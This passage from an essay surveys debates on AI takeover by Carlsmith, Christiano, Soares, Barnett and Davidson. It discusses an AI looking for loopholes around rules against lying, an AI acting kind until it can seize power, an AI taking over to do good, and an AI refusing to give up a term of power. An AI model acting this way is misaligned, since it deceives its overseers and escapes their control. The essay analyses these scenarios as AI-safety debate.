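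Assuming that failures are independent can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. One failure may lead to others, as it did for the policemen who found each massacre easier than the last. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a temptation that works on one will probably work on thousands at once. Temptations also don't arise at random if the agent is looking for a way around its rules. An AI that wants to make money and has learned not to lie may look for a plan that is equally harmful but doesn't quite count as lying. Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to relying on such rules.

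He also suggests improving the odds by giving an AI few opportunities to seize power. An agent that resists 99.9% of temptations has a 99% chance of resisting ten in a row. People do the same with one another when they require two signatures on a large cheque. Limiting opportunities becomes less useful as an AI becomes more capable, because a superintelligence could find ones that nobody had thought to remove.

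Not every failure would be a disaster, either. Most people have lied, and societies still function, partly because others notice the damage and repair it. The calculation is frightening only when a single failure can't be reversed, such as an agent taking permanent control of the world.

### A trillionth part kindness

The optimistic reading starts from the observation that most people get through the day without harming anyone, even though their values conflict. A reader of Carlsmith offered a toy example in which everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if the others starve. They would all still agree to build an AI that fed everybody, and nobody would need to control it as long as it included them.

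But an AI that humans did not control would need its own reasons to include them. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that very slight kindness might be enough, meaning a little care about what weaker beings want even when they can do nothing in return. He thought people had at least this much. People kill cows to get something they want, but he thought they would not do so for an arbitrarily trivial reason. He also believed humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weak creatures it lived among.

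A superintelligence might need far less than that. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of this would be roughly twenty times the power humanity now uses. Leaving the Earth its ordinary sunlight would take more, but still only about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

Christiano was replying to an essay by Nate Soares, and thought that Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident that an AI would not care even one part in a trillion. He wrote that the one kind of intelligent mind we have seen has some kindness. Any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species was not kind itself, so we did not pick this trait just because humans have it. We would be doing that if we argued that AIs will like art because we do.

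He also argued that a mind with a large, untidy collection of preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to behave well towards them, whereas evolution involved no such deliberate training. He took seriously the counterargument that human kindness evolved when our ancestors weren't smart enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agreed that if this training often made kindness a handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

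Soares replied that satisfying weak beings' preferences is an ambiguous goal. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers survived. It is also unclear what the AI should do for a baby, who has hardly any considered preferences yet. Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it asked for. An AI might likewise spend a trillionth of its resources on some improved version of us that we would find horrible.

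That objection seems right about what the kindness would have to be like. Breeders who gave pugs flat faces were fond of pugs, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2024, that rich agents don't give things away just because they can easily afford to. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Christiano could answer that very rich people usually give something to somebody, but that is far from a guarantee for any particular recipient, which is what humanity would need.

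Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and objected mainly to colleagues who treated those deaths as certain.

### Would anyone be safe with all the power?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asked whether some common arguments against trusting AI would also rule out trusting any human. He began with Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future optimised for values slightly different from ours would be worth almost nothing. For example, a superintelligence that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might have us repeat one wonderful experience for ever. One that didn't mind whether our experiences were real might put everyone in machines that produced pleasant illusions.

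Carlsmith noticed that some of his friends would be happy with such futures. If Yudkowsky is right, a universe ruled by those friends would lose nearly everything of value, much as one ruled by an AI that wanted only paperclips would.

People with different values agree about ordinary life because they all formed their values on ordinary cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track through the city, so a passenger going a few stops can take any of them, but they end in towns many miles apart. A utilitarian and a devout believer both give to charity and condemn theft, but with unlimited power the utilitarian might fill the universe with creatures in drugged bliss, and the believer might fill it with endless worship. Even two self-described utilitarians could want very different futures,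 since one who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with life, while one who wants only to prevent suffering might prefer it empty.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that a person should trust nobody else with great power. They shouldn't trust themselves a year from now either, because reading a book or falling in love may have changed them slightly by then. Carlsmith calls this attitude "deeper atheism" because people who hold it have no faith in any values but their own. He doesn't hold it, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-maker would.

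There are several ways to avoid the conclusion. People's values might converge if they thought about them for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Value may also be less fragile than Yudkowsky believes. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who remarked that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but that AI face generators almost never leave out the nose.

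One of Carlsmith's readers suggested a third possibility, that Alice may want Bob to get what he wants even if she does not want the same things herself. If she became all-powerful and pursued her values to an extreme, they would not diverge from Bob's, because they would refer to his. This is close to what caring means in this dispute, and it makes caring about others a better safeguard than agreeing with them, although Alice would still have to keep caring about Bob after she no longer needed him. Another reader distrusted even himself with unlimited power, and thought he could work out how to use it well only among equals who could argue with him.

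### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett accepted that humans would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. He thought many people really believed something stronger, that each additional powerful agent whose values differ from ours makes us worse off. If that is true, and human values differ as much as Carlsmith suggests, then ordinary population growth must be bad for us, because every new person takes a share of the power and wants different things.

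Barnett considers that absurd. With 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion, each would have ten times the share of world power, but he doubts that anyone would be better off. More people make more discoveries and can specialise more, so everyone gets a smaller share of a much larger total. He saw no reason why it should be different if most of the newcomers were AIs of roughly human ability. (He made an exception for AIs that were warlike, stood apart from human culture or naturally banded together against people.)

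This is a good argument against fearing different values as such. It works less well against the fear of a superintelligence. Newborns are helpless and spend many years learning how to live with the people already here, and none has ever grown up able to overpower everyone else combined. A reader also objected that most new people come to care about others to some extent. If all the new people would betray anyone as soon as it benefited them, population growth would be terrible even if they were excellent inventors.

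Barnett's and Carlsmith's views are closer than they first seem. Barnett's example is reassuring because no one in it has power over everybody else. Carlsmith concluded that much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power, since giving anyone complete control of the future would be frightening. But he warned against taking much comfort from this, because AI might destroy that balance, and then the AI's values would matter a great deal.

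In his later review, Carlsmith argued that developers should build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error than trying to build one with values good enough for a dictator. Suppose Bob and Sally both refuse to lie but disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical statement would count as a lie. We could trust either of them in nearly any real situation. But if we asked each to fill the universe with as much honesty as possible, their small disagreement might matter enormously.

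People with serious moral flaws can still refuse power, as George Washington, a slaveholder, did when he turned down the chance to become king. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on an AI that is smarter than we are and has strange motives, even if it has refused power so far.

### An AI ruler or a human one

If most people would be unsafe with unlimited power, a human dictator might be no better than an AI one. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares one person or a small group using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over for itself.

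Davidson first compared an average human with an average future AI, and expected the AI to be kinder. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still learn during their lives that selfishness can benefit them. Developers can try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI's actions, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than parents can watch a child's. Davidson thought the AI models of the time were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

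But average humans and average AIs don't take over the world. We have to compare the humans who would with the AIs that would, and that can reverse the ranking. Davidson illustrated this with a graph of two bell curves, but it can also be shown with invented numbers. Suppose we score humans and AIs for goodness, with the average human at 0, and that only agents who score below −2 would seize power.

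| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 2 | 6.7% | −2.9 |

The AIs are better on average, but we know less about what their values will be, so their scores are more spread out. As a result, the AIs that would seize power are worse than the humans who would.

Davidson then gave two reasons to doubt this picture. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws and other people's rights. An AI with kind goals but no such respect might take over to do good. A takeover would prove that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to make it kind.

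The other reason is that the humans who would seize power may be much worse than a bell curve suggests. They are more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some would want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and Davidson thought an AI was less likely to have these motives. He allowed that a ruler who already had everything might have little reason to mistreat anyone. On balance, he leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

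Davidson's optimism came from training in which people reward a model for being helpful, honest and harmless. But he expected future models to get much more of their training from tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software. That would reward motives like finishing on time and avoiding unnecessary work, and an AI that ruled the world with those motives might do little that people value. He suggested training AI programmers in simulated companies and sometimes rating how they treated their colleagues and customers. Developers have since greatly increased automatically scored training, and the tests on o3 suggest that his worry was justified.

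### Objections to Davidson

Most of the objections came from readers of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Davidson if alignment is easy, but expected training that rewards results to make it hard. If alignment is hard, he argued, an AI would be more likely to take over and would also have worse values when it did.

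Another reader thought that good behaviour in training is no evidence about the values of a sufficiently capable AI. Even one that wanted only paperclips would be as nice as possible until it had a chance to take over, because that would earn it high rewards. If so, AIs' behaviour doesn't support Davidson's starting point that they are kinder than people on average. The reader also thought a takeover would hardly change anyone's estimate of the AI's values, since they were almost certainly bad to begin with. This argument goes too far for current models, which mostly got their good behaviour from imitation and often misbehave when it doesn't benefit them. But it becomes more plausible as models get better at recognising tests.

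A third objection is that AI rulers are more likely than human rulers to cause human extinction. One reader argued that almost no human wants everybody else dead, because beyond food and comfort, people mostly want things from other people, even if only their fear. Things may also improve later as long as people survive. Another reader replied that no human has ever been able to do without everyone else. Hitler needed Germans to fight his wars, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace most of the population with machines whose company he preferred. The evidence on past tyrants can't settle this, because they all needed soldiers and farmers.

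Some readers thought people would at least have a better chance against a human dictator than against an AI, because he would sleep, grow old and depend on supporters. Others answered that his AI would keep working while he slept and might find a way to stop him ageing. This makes a human takeover look more like an AI takeover than Davidson's title suggests. It also means that obedience in AI is only a partial protection, because an AI that never disobeys will not seize power for itself but might seize it for its owner.

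One reader rejected the claim that AIs are better than people, arguing that people "talk a nicer game than they act" and that AIs facing the same temptations would probably do the same. But the reader added that a large company has more to lose from bad behaviour than an individual does. Restaurant chains often treat customers better than small restaurants do for this reason, and AI companies might train their models to behave well because each model's conduct affects the whole company's reputation. This incentive would stop working if the model no longer needed customers.

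Someone else had begun muttering "Claude for President" when government annoyed him. He asked one of Anthropic's models whether a future version would serve as a guardian of humanity for a limited term. It answered that it would be very reluctant and would worry about power corrupting its values. He thought developers could prevent that by using a fixed copy that never learned anything new. But a copy that couldn't learn would understand the world less and less well, and if it refused to leave when its term ended, nobody could remove it.
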